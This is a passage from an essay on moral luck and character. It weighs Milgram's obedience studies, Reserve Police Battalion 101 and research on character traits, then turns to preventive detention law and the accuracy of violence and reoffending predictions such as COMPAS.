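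One could object that the emigrant was at least disposed to become a man who would serve the regime. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) argues that we have not fully specified a disposition until we have said in what circumstances it operates. In Kittle's example, Ally, a metallurgist, tests metal rods at 10 to 20 kelvin. Many that break in the laboratory would not break in her kitchen, but a rod she takes home is still disposed to break when dropped in extreme cold. Likewise, an emigrant might carry to Buenos Aires a disposition to serve after ten years of dictatorship, if his own impressionability would have let the regime change him.

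A person may be disposed to do wrong after long and harsh treatment, but this probably does him little discredit. The longer and harsher the treatment would have to be, the more people are likely to share the disposition, and the less it distinguishes one of them from another.

Nagel's story does not settle which description is right, and several may fit the same man. He may already have been contemptuous but restrained by Argentine law, and courteous to his Jewish customers only because he needed their business. Shahvisi's emigration figures may show that some emigrants would have committed atrocities if they had stayed, but not how many already had the vices when they left.

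### A conscience that always wins

The packing, the sorcerer and the second prison officer each block a disposition from outside. Obstacles can also be inside a person. Viktor, an office manager, feels a strong urge to humiliate his subordinates whenever they make a mistake, but his conscience stops him every time. Does he have a cruel disposition?

Unlike Jimmy, who keeps away from the restaurant, Viktor meets the trigger every week.

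Randolph Clarke thinks finks and masks can be intrinsic. He describes a strong man who develops a condition that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. The man still has his muscles, and Clarke thinks he is strong until he touches one. Clarke also recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he had the power to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball masked it. By this reasoning, Viktor may be disposed to humiliate people but have a conscience that masks the disposition.

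Choi answers that such reasoning leads us to attribute absurd dispositions to things. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, but it forms a dense protective skin on first contact with oxygen. We say that it is not disposed to rust, rather than that it masks its own disposition to rust. Likewise, a healthy bird is not disposed to drop out of the sky, although it weighs enough to fall. By Choi's reasoning, Viktor is not disposed to humiliate anyone.

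Handfield and Bird reach a similar conclusion in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, which concerns what it is to follow a rule. Some philosophers hold that people who make mistakes are still disposed to follow the rule, but that their other dispositions interfere. Handfield and Bird object that some of the interfering states are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent. This would count against calling Viktor cruel if what holds him back is a conscience that has been part of him since childhood, but not if it is a passing fear of losing his job.

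Kittle offers a way to decide between Clarke and Choi. It is absurd to ascribe two opposed dispositions to the same thing if both operate in the same circumstances and nearly always prevail. The bird flies in practically every situation in which it might otherwise fall, so it has no disposition to fall in those situations, though it is disposed to fall in a vacuum. Clarke could have been disposed both to score and to drop the ball, because nobody has to score on every run to count as able to score. If a footballer scores on, say, 30 per cent of runs and drops the ball on 20 per cent, we can ascribe both dispositions.

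On this approach, Viktor's case depends on the word "always." If he would restrain himself in all 100 variants of a subordinate's mistake, he is not disposed to humiliate people in ordinary office life. If drink or exhaustion would overcome his conscience in 15 of them, he has some disposition to do so, though much less than a colleague who would do it in 80. He may also have a strong disposition to humiliate people when drunk, just as the bird has a strong disposition to fall in a vacuum.

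One could defend Clarke's side by imagining that a brain injury destroys Viktor's conscience and changes nothing else, and that he starts humiliating people the next day. The injury only took something away, so the cruelty was apparently there before. Choi could reply that Viktor gained the disposition when he lost what had prevented it. Lewis would allow that a thing can have opposite dispositions at the same time. A glass might have one intrinsic property that disposes it to break and another that would remove the first if anything struck it. Lewis finds this consequence of his analysis "surprising, but unobjectionable". But the glass's second property is a fink, while Viktor's conscience acts more like a mask, since his urge to humiliate people returns the following week.

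Much of the disagreement about Viktor disappears if we separate what he does from what he feels. He is disposed to *feel* an urge to humiliate people, and nothing masks this disposition, because he feels the urge whenever somebody makes a mistake. Choi denies only that Viktor is disposed to *act* on it. Viktor can deserve credit for his restraint and still be at fault for the urge, like the furious but restrained friend in Adams's example.

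The dispute matters more for a man whose conscience stops the urge from ever forming. He feels nothing when a subordinate blunders, and the only sign of cruelty is that he would become cruel if he lost his conscience. Clarke's reasoning might still support calling him cruel. Choi's view implies that he is not cruel, and Hume, on Chamberlain's reading, would have to agree with Choi.

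## What studies show about how people act under pressure

A philosopher can stipulate that Konrad, the stationer, would have enjoyed having a prisoner in his power. For a real person we need evidence, and most people never face a situation that would settle the question. But psychologists have created milder situations in laboratories, and historians have studied ordinary men who faced a real one.

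### Milgram's experiments

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested how far people would go in hurting a stranger when ordered to. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version with 40 men who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man met an accountant whom Milgram had trained to pose as another volunteer, and a rigged draw made the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the participant to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts.

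The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the participant to count silence as a wrong answer. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter went through four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, 40 men were told to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. None of them stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen refused to continue at some point between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 went on to 450. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered.

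Milgram ran 23 versions in all, and the results varied enormously. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the figures from his archive.

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else presses the switch and the participant only reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| The learner pounds on the wall but does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| The learner's cries come through the wall | 25 of 40 |
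| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves the room and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

In the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment where going to 450 volts meant obeying, 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants went that far. That average means little, because Milgram added versions one at a time to explore particular ideas, and a different set would have produced a different average. The results of single versions are also imprecise. Two versions differed only in which actors played the experimenter and the learner, and 26 of 40 people obeyed in one but 20 of 40 in the other. Chance cannot explain the gap between 37 and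 1, however.

Lönnqvist (2026) adds in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that Milgram adjusted his procedure beforehand until it produced a lot of obedience, and edited his teaching film to play down the people who resisted. So the famous figure of about two thirds of participants obeying comes from a situation adjusted to produce obedience, and doesn't measure how often people obey cruel orders in general.

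Researchers can no longer ethically repeat the full experiment, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protests aloud. In Milgram's comparable version, 33 of 40 people continued past that point, and 26 of those 33, or 79 per cent, went on to the maximum of 450 volts. Burger found that 70 per cent of his participants were ready to continue past 150 volts. If 79 per cent of them would also have gone on to 450 volts, about 55 per cent of all his participants would have reached it. This estimate is itself a claim about what people would have done, and it assumes that people who get past 150 volts behave now as they did in 1962.

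*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) used a similar short version in Poland. Of the 40 participants who only tested the learner, 90 per cent went to 150 volts, compared with 77.5 per cent of another 40 who had first taught him the words, though the difference could be chance. People seem much less willing to carry out some other kinds of order. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), only 30 per cent of participants obeyed throughout when told to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task.

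### Did they believe it?

The experiments are much weaker evidence about wrongdoing if the participants did not believe they were hurting anyone. Milgram asked the men in his 1963 study how painful the last shocks had been, and their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) also describes an earlier analysis of 91 interviews recorded right after the sessions, in which most of the obedient participants said they had thought the learner was not really being harmed.

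Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reply in *True believers* that disbelief in the shocks cannot easily explain how participants behaved or what they said about the experience. They make the case more briefly in a Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They argue that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief, and that people who thought the shocks were fake would have had no reason to be so distressed. They also count 20 replications of Milgram's work around the world.

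The two sides interpret the questionnaires differently, and the answers are hard to trust because a man who has just pressed the 450-volt switch has a strong motive to say, and perhaps to believe, that he never thought the shocks were real. So even if doubters gave stronger shocks, their doubt may not be why they continued. Perry's analysis is a good reason to think that fewer than 26 of the 40 men knowingly tortured a stranger, but nobody can now say how many fewer.

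### Why they went on

The reason people obeyed matters for the character view, on which the emigrant's guilt depends on the trait that would have made him serve.

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. Other psychologists think many participants kept giving shocks mainly because they were afraid or embarrassed to confront the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski report that on average about 55 per cent of participants went to the end in versions of the experiment where stopping meant defying the experimenter face to face, but only about 11 per cent in versions where it did not.

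A less flattering theory is that Milgram's obedient participants sided with the experimenter and thought the research was worth the learner's suffering. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged some of Milgram's versions and found that people gave stronger shocks when they identified more with the experimenter than with the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski object that experts judged that participants in Milgram's best-known version would identify more with the learner, yet 62.5 per cent of the participants obeyed.

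Recordings of the sessions make the theory of willing participation harder to believe. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light* (Dolan, 2016) reports a study of 117 recordings in which both obedient and defiant participants tried to resist. The psychologist David Kaposi listened to 140 sessions and found that the experimenter hardly ever tried to inspire or bully anyone. In The Open University's *'Please continue'*, he explains that the experimenter mostly just repeated that phrase, which nearly always worked, but participants tended to leave at once when the experimenter argued with them.

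Kaposi and David Sumeghy have since checked whether people followed the rules of the supposed memory test, which required a sequence of five steps for every shock. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes their results from 136 recordings. Nobody who went to 450 volts followed the procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4 per cent of the sequences, most often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Those who eventually refused had broken it in only 30.6 per cent of the sequences before they stopped. This counts against the idea that obedient participants were devoted to the science, but it doesn't show what they felt, since someone who reads over a scream may be callous or may be desperate to finish.

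### What people say they would do

Milgram also asked people to predict the results. Fourteen Yale psychology students estimated on average that 1.2 per cent of participants would go to 450 volts, and none guessed more than 3 per cent. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram recalls that psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to go to the highest shock. In his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, he reported that all 110 people he asked how they themselves would act thought they would refuse at some point.

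Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, in *To defy or not to defy* (2012), compared predictions and behaviour more directly. An experimenter told 149 students that sensory deprivation had badly frightened earlier volunteers, then asked them to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting others for a study of it. They could comply, refuse, or report the experimenter to a research committee. Of these students, 77 per cent complied, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported him. When the researchers described the same situation to a separate group of 138 students, fewer than 4 per cent said they would comply, and nearly two thirds said they would report him.

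If the two groups were alike, 77 per cent of the students would have complied. Only 4 per cent expected to, so at least three quarters of the 96 per cent who said they would not comply would have complied. The students also expected other people to comply more often than they would themselves, though still far less often than people actually did.

Shahvisi says that hypothetical moral tests are "prone to grade inflation", especially when everyone already knows the right answers, and suggests that we look at how we respond to persecution now and extrapolate backwards. That is sensible advice, because how people act in a real situation is better evidence than what they sincerely predict they would do. This suggests that people who are sure they would have sheltered a Jewish family should not put much weight on their certainty.

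However, people do not always underestimate circumstances. Chicago Booth Review describes research by James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz on employees who report wrongdoing at work. Moral concerns did much to explain who reported it, but people wrongly predicted that features of the organisation would matter much more. So a habit of crediting everything to character does not fully explain the mistake in the obedience studies.

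### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Nobody died in Milgram's laboratory, and the experimenter assured participants that the shocks would cause no permanent damage. The members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, by contrast, knew they were killing people. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, reconstructs their conduct, mainly from statements that prosecutors in Hamburg took in the 1960s. Most of the men were middle-aged, came from Hamburg and were too old for the army, and nobody had picked them for their zeal.

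On 13 July 1942, outside the Polish town of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp told the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 that they had to round up the town's Jews and shoot the women, the children and the old. He was visibly upset, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Out of nearly 500 men, about a dozen stepped forward, and Trapp protected them from an angry officer. More dropped out after the killing began, by asking for other duties or by keeping out of sight. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of the men called on to shoot kept shooting until about 1,500 people were dead.

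Browning thinks the men's main motive was conformity. Stepping out meant leaving comrades to do a horrible job and looking weak in front of them. He also mentions careers, deference to authority, years of propaganda and the brutalising effect of the killing itself. He compares the men with Milgram's participants. The comparison is limited because Milgram's participants became much less obedient when they had to touch the learner, whereas the policemen shot people at point-blank range.

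Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, examined much of the same testimony in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but argued that a murderous antisemitism was widespread in Germany long before the war, and that the men killed because they thought it was right. He discounted the men's excuses because they were talking to prosecutors. According to CNRS News, he objected that explanations based on obedience ignore ideology and who the victims were. This is a fair objection to relying on Milgram alone, because Milgram's participants had no reason to hate the learner. Browning answered that the battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism but showed little sign of behaving differently. Because there were so few of them, this is limited evidence.

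If Goldhagen is right, a typical German who left for Argentina in 1930 probably took the hatred with him, and the character view can condemn him for it. On Browning's account, most of what made the policemen killers came later, from the war, the regime and the men around them, so the emigrant would have been more like Martin's dead wire than like Konrad.

Both accounts are compatible with blaming Trapp's men, because his offer gave them a real alternative and those who took it did not suffer for it.

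### Being asked to help

Luck in circumstances also affects who gets the chance to be good. Some people risked their lives to hide Jews from the Nazis, though most of their neighbours did not. According to Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self*, most rescuers began only after a friend or acquaintance asked them. They often started with something small, such as smuggling food into a ghetto, before sheltering somebody for years.

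Federico Varese and Meir Yaish studied this using interviews with rescuers and non-rescuers. *Altruism*, an early version of their paper, points out that people who wanted to help might not know how, and could not be sure that a request was genuine, when helping the wrong person could have severe consequences. A direct request solved the first problem. The published version, *The importance of being asked* (2000), concludes that opportunities and situational factors were crucial.

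Varese and Yaish also think people asked rescuers for help because the rescuers had signalled that they were disposed to give it. Fugitives had good reason to choose carefully. So a bystander who says "nobody asked me" may have been unlucky, or may have given his neighbours the impression that it would be dangerous to ask him. In Thomson's case, by contrast, it is pure chance that nobody approaches one of the judges.

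Kroneberg, Yaish and Stocké (2010) argue in *Norms and Rationality in Electoral Participation and in the Rescue of Jews* that people normally weigh costs and benefits, but that those with strong enough moral convictions act on them without doing so. Their analysis of people who rescued Jews supports this. If they are right, some people's conduct depends much less on circumstances than other people's does, and a rescuer with such convictions would probably have helped in a wide range of situations.

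### Is there such a thing as character?

Findings like Milgram's have led some philosophers to doubt that people have the traits the character view relies on. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that we tend to explain conduct by character when the situation explains it better, and that there may be no good evidence for character traits at all. John Doris took a more moderate position in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepting that people have narrow, stable tendencies, such as being honest in exams, but denying that these usually amount to broad traits such as honesty in general.

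In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a theological college to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. The students' stated religious outlook did not predict who would stop.

Older research supports the idea that honesty is not a single trait. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The correlation between a child's conduct on one test and on another was only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

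Defenders of character reply that one act is a poor measure of a person. The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that we should average over many acts, as an exam averages over many questions. If single acts correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *k* acts correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.23, two sets of 10 tests correlate at 2.3 / 3.07, or about 0.75. So some children are more honest than others, and we can identify them by averaging over many tests.

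That is a good answer to Harman, but it is less useful for judging the emigrant, because we want to know about one act. The same mathematics implies that the average of a child's earlier tests, however many there are, cannot correlate with the next single test at more than the square root of *r*, which is about 0.48. Knowing exactly how honest a child generally is would therefore account for only about 23 per cent of the variation in what children do on a given occasion. This is not a serious problem for the character view, which judges the general trait, but it is for the counterfactual view, which depends on what a person would do on a single occasion.

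Defenders also point out that people differ inside the same experiment. Milgram gave all 40 men the same orders in the same words, and 14 refused. Because the situation was the same for everyone, the difference must come from something about the men or how they happened to feel that day. Researchers have looked for the traits responsible, including empathy, authoritarianism and conscientiousness, but the results are mixed. Burger found some evidence that empathic concern and a desire for control affected whether people obeyed, whereas Bocchiaro and colleagues found no personality measure that distinguished those who complied from those who refused or reported the experimenter.

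Situations do not predict individual acts especially well either. In 1983 the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the effects in several classic experiments, including Milgram's and Darley and Batson's, into correlations. The correlations were about 0.4, not much higher than those of up to about 0.3 that critics had dismissed as too weak to support belief in traits.

This evidence fits the view that having a trait means responding in a certain way in enough cases. It counts against assuming that a cruel act reveals a generally cruel person, or that a kind neighbour would also be kind in uniform. Doris's narrow traits may be enough for the character view, but they would make many of its judgments narrower.

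### From a group to one person

Suppose 65 of every 100 people obey in some situation. It could be that 65 are certain to obey and 35 are certain to refuse, or that each person has a 65 per cent chance of obeying. An experiment that tests each person once cannot distinguish these possibilities, and testing people twice does not work if they know the experiment's secret the second time. The difference is crucial for the counterfactual view. In the first case, there is a truth about what each person would do, but in the second there may be only a probability, which is what Zimmerman fell back on in the case of Georg.

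When participants in Milgram's experiments could hear the learner's cries and nobody else refused, 25 of 40 gave the strongest shock. When two other teachers refused, 4 of 40 did. If the two groups were alike and each person would respond in a settled way to each version, at most 10 per cent of people would obey in both, so at least 52.5 per cent would obey in the first and refuse in the second. These figures are rough because each group had only 40 people, but for about half of the people Milgram tested, whether they gave the strongest shock seems to have depended on whether two strangers objected, though we can't tell from the figures which people these were.

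A group rate also describes only that group. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 men like the emigrant would have ended up in a killing unit if they had stayed, and that 80 per cent of men in such units would have shot people. If that is all we know about him, there is an 80 per cent chance that he would have shot people if he had been a policeman at Józefów, but only a 0.8 per cent chance that he would have done so if he had stayed in Germany. Zimmerman's view depends on the first figure, while the second is closer to what matters for Peels.

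Either figure should change as soon as we learn something about the man himself. If he had once lost a job for refusing to cheat a customer, or had gone along with the bullying of a Jewish colleague, we would have reason to move our estimate for him away from the average. Courts also reason from a group to one person when they detain people because of predictions about them. If a prisoner is released, the prediction about him can turn out to be wrong, but no later event can show whether an estimate of what the emigrant would have done was right.

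## Detaining people for what they are predicted to do

If a court keeps a man in prison because it predicts he would be violent outside, nobody sees what he would have done. The prediction becomes a counterfactual, much like the claim that the emigrant would have served in the camp. Judges and legislators mostly refuse to punish people based on such predictions, but many countries detain people based on them, and in Texas they can decide whether a convicted murderer is sentenced to death.

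### Punishing people for a condition

Criminal courts generally punish only acts and some failures to act. Thomson's untempted judge could admit to a friend that he would take a bribe and still have committed no crime. Even an attempt requires an act. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, requires a "substantial step" towards the crime.

In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute that made it an offence to be addicted to narcotics, punishable by at least 90 days in jail. A Los Angeles police officer had seen scars and needle marks on Robinson's arms. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him for the condition alone, and that an addict could be arrested at any time before he reformed. The Court ruled that imprisoning someone for being addicted was cruel and unusual punishment. It treated addiction as an illness that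 people can contract innocently, and wrote that even one day in prison would be cruel and unusual for the "crime" of having a common cold.

This ruling protects people less than it seems to. The justices objected to punishing people for a condition, but they added that a state could force addicts into treatment and confine them while it lasted, just as it could quarantine the sick. On Adams's view, the comparison with illness fits greed or cruelty badly, because we can be to blame for such states even though we did not choose them. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the Supreme Court left *Robinson* in place but allowed an Oregon city to punish homeless people for camping on public land, because camping is an act.

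Lawyers also disagree about how much of an act punishment requires. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, writing with Stephen Morse in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), argue that people deserve punishment only for culpable choices, and that would-be killers have not made the crucial choice until they do something they can't take back. In *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, Walen (2010) gives the example of a man who chases his enemy through a crowd, waving a gun and looking for a clean shot, but loses him. On their theory, the man is culpable only for frightening people, like a practical joker with a toy gun, because he might still have decided not to fire. Walen thinks this treats an attempted murder as a prank. Anyone who blames people for what they try to do can agree with Walen, since the man was already trying to kill. But Alexander and Ferzan's reason, that he might still have changed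 his mind, applies much more strongly to someone who has only a bad character or a high risk score.

### The question Texas asks its juries

After a Texas jury convicts someone of capital murder, it must decide whether there is a probability that he would commit violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. In 1978 a jury had to decide this about Thomas Barefoot, who had murdered a police officer. He had four earlier convictions for nonviolent drug and firearms offences. He had also escaped from a jail in New Mexico, where he was facing charges of statutory rape.

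The prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. Each listened to a long hypothetical question about a man with Barefoot's history and predicted that the man would be violent. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury deliberated for an hour and gave the answers that required a death sentence.

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that psychiatrists were wrong in two out of three predictions of long-term violence. The Court nevertheless upheld Barefoot's death sentence. Justice White pointed out that the Court had already allowed juries to consider future dangerousness, and thought it would make little sense to let jurors predict violence but forbid psychiatrists to. Judges also make such predictions when they decide on bail. White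 remarked that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and he trusted cross-examination to expose bad predictions.

Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that jurors would give a doctor's opinion far too much weight. He noted that courts almost always exclude lie-detector evidence, although a skilled examiner is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and he said that the psychiatrists' predictions were less reliable than a coin flip.

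The comparison with a coin is not quite fair. If 5 per cent of prisoners would be violent, about 5 per cent of those picked by tossing a coin would be violent. A psychiatrist who is right about one in three of the people he picks does much better. But this doesn't help Grigson, who claimed certainty when the evidence at best supported a chance of one in three. White's comparison with bail is also weak, because a judge can correct a mistake about bail, whereas Texas executed Barefoot in 1984.

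Perlin, Harmon and Geiger (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, call *Barefoot* the most roundly criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. Texas still asks its juries about future violence. The Texas Defender Service's report on such predictions, *Deadly Speculation*, opens with the case of Gerald Mason, who killed two California police officers while fleeing from a kidnapping and rape. The facts of his crime would have given any psychiatrist good reason to predict more violence, but everyone took him for a law-abiding citizen until he pleaded guilty nearly 46 years later.

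### Detention that courts do not call punishment

In 1984 Congress allowed federal judges to hold defendants before trial if no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people. Prosecutors used the law against Anthony Salerno, the alleged boss of the Genovese crime family. The Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), reasoning that Congress meant to prevent danger, not to punish. The majority stressed that the law covered only serious charges and required clear and convincing evidence at a hearing.

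Justice Marshall asked in dissent what would happen if a jury acquitted such a defendant. The government would have to release him, even if the evidence that he was dangerous had not changed. So the detention must depend on the criminal charge, although the defendant is presumed innocent until a jury convicts him.

Other laws allow detention after a sentence has ended. Leroy Hendricks had molested children for decades, and in 1994, when he was due for release, Kansas had him committed indefinitely as a "sexually violent predator". Its new statute applied to people who had been convicted of or charged with a sexually violent offence, and who had a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made them likely to offend again. Hendricks testified that he could not control the urge when he was under stress. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), five of the nine justices held that his commitment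 was not a second punishment, partly because the state used his past crimes only as evidence of his condition. Hume thought we should treat all actions as signs of something lasting in a person, but he was explaining praise and blame, whereas the justices said that no blame was involved.

Five years later, in *Kansas v. Crane*, the Supreme Court required proof that the person has serious difficulty controlling his behaviour, though not that he is completely unable to. Without such a limit, the state could detain any criminal who was likely to reoffend. Morse, a law professor, thinks it is inconsistent for the state to punish a man because he was responsible for what he did and then detain him because he cannot be trusted to control himself.

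### M's extra years and England's indefinite sentences

German courts can order preventive detention to follow a prison sentence. In 1986 a court gave a man known as M five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention. At the time, a first order of preventive detention could last no more than ten years. Germany abolished this limit in 1998, and the courts kept M in custody after his ten years ran out in 2001. In *M v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had violated his right to liberty and had increased his punishment retroactively. The German government said that the detention was preventive. The court concluded that it was punishment because of how the state treated M, who lived in a wing of an ordinary prison under much the same conditions as other long-term prisoners.

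In 2011 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that preventive detention must be clearly different from prison and include real efforts at therapy, and a new law followed in 2013. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted some later orders. In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) it allowed the detention of a murderer with a mental disorder who was held in a separate centre where he could get treatment.

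England and Wales created a harsher system in 2005. Judges could give a sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) to people they considered dangerous who had committed one of a list of violent or sexual offences. The judge set a minimum term, often quite short, to punish the offence. After that, the prisoner stayed in custody until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. He therefore had to convince the board that he would not be violent outside prison, which he could not show while he was still inside.

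Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. In June of that year the prisons held 6,078 IPP prisoners who had never been released, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026), and 832 of them remained on 30 September 2026. Another 1,415 were back in prison on 30 June after probation officials recalled them, according to the Ministry's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). About eight in ten of the never-released prisoners who had completed their minimum terms had served at least ten years beyond them.

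Some of these sentences were unlawful from the start. *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) describes how Niki Haycock received an IPP sentence in 2006 for offences that the law did not cover. The Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026, after he had spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a correct sentence. By late September, a review had sent 25 IPP cases to the Court of Appeal that year, according to The Justice Gap (2026).

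On 30 August 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the government would legislate to end the remaining sentences before the current parliament finishes, according to BriefTea's *Burnham to end indefinite jail terms by parliament's end*. The government also plans to free some IPP prisoners to ease overcrowding, as Shead (2026) reports in *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences*. The Howard League, a penal reform charity, welcomed the announcement and said ministers now had to prepare people for release after years of unjust imprisonment. Before this change of policy, officials expected at least 520 of the never-released prisoners to still be in custody in March 2030, according to figures in The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail*.

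### How often the predictions come true

Mistaken detentions are usually hard to detect, because a harmless person in custody looks the same as a dangerous one whom custody prevents from doing harm. The Supreme Court's 1966 ruling in *Baxstrom v. Herold* accidentally exposed many of these mistakes. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital after his prison sentence ended, without the procedure it used for other people. The Court ruled this unconstitutional, and the state moved 967 patients from secure hospitals to ordinary ones, although psychiatrists had certified them as mentally ill and dangerous.

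The sociologist Henry Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that only 20 per cent of them assaulted anybody over the next four and a half years, and only 24 went back to secure hospitals. They had already spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals, and many were middle-aged by then, so the figures may exaggerate how often psychiatrists would be wrong about 25-year-old men who have just stabbed someone.

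Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza then studied younger defendants in New York whom courts had found unfit to stand trial. Psychiatrists had called 96 of those who returned to the community dangerous, and police later arrested 13 of them (14 per cent) for violent crimes. Police also arrested 11 of the 70 whom psychiatrists had called not dangerous (16 per cent) for such crimes. The predictions did not help the courts identify which of these defendants would later be arrested for violence.

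A Massachusetts team led by Harry Kozol reported better results with a group of mostly sex offenders. Among patients the team considered safe, 8 per cent committed violent offences after release, compared with 34.7 per cent of those it considered dangerous. Steadman argued that the comparison was unsound because some of the patients in the safer group had been free for much less time and so had less opportunity to offend. Even on its own figures, the team wrongly called nearly two people dangerous for every one it identified correctly.

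Research has since moved from asking whether someone is dangerous to estimating how likely violence is. Steadman (2000), *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, treats this likelihood as an assessor's estimate rather than a trait of the person. The estimate is based on the person's history, present condition and future surroundings, and it can change. A disposition such as Ruth's greed is quite different, because she has it whatever anyone knows about her. One of the larger studies of this kind followed 939 psychiatric patients after they left hospital, of whom 18.6 per cent were violent. Steadman's team found three groups in which, on average, 45 per cent were violent within 20 weeks, and four in which 5 per cent were. That is a real improvement, but 55 per cent of the people in the highest-risk groups were not violent in that time.

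Courts in several American states use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with the later records of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Of the people the program marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20 per cent did so within two years. The program also wrongly marked black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its makers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. Statisticians have since proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score usually cannot have both the same meaning and the same error rates for each group.

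In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly about 65 per cent of the time. Untrained people recruited online did nearly as well from a short description of each defendant, and a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did just as well as the program. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that people matched the program when told after each case whether they had been right, but did worse without this feedback, which judges usually don't get. More elaborate tools may not help much. In *Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* (2018), Wolf, Fanshawe and colleagues say that existing approaches to assessing violence in secure hospitals may have reached a ceiling, and they use Swedish records to develop a simpler rule that would take staff less time.

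### How many people are detained for each crime prevented

A tool's accuracy alone does not show how many people a court would detain unnecessarily. Suppose a tool marks as dangerous 70 per cent of the people who would be violent and 30 per cent of those who would not, and a court detains everyone it marks. The results for 1,000 people depend on the base rate, the proportion who would be violent if released.

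| People out of 1,000 who would be violent | Detained who would have been violent | Detained who would not | Unnecessary detentions per correct one | Released who are violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 285 | 8.1 | 15 |
| 200 | 140 | 240 | 1.7 | 60 |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 0.4 | 150 |

The tool is equally good in every row. In the first row, it marks 285 of the 950 harmless people (30 per cent) and only 35 of the 50 who would be violent. Serious violence is usually rare, so this row is the most realistic for the worst crimes. The court could detain only people with the highest scores, but then it would miss more of those who would be violent. If a stricter threshold caught 40 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others, the court would detain 20 people correctly and 95 unnecessarily, and 30 people who would be violent would go free.

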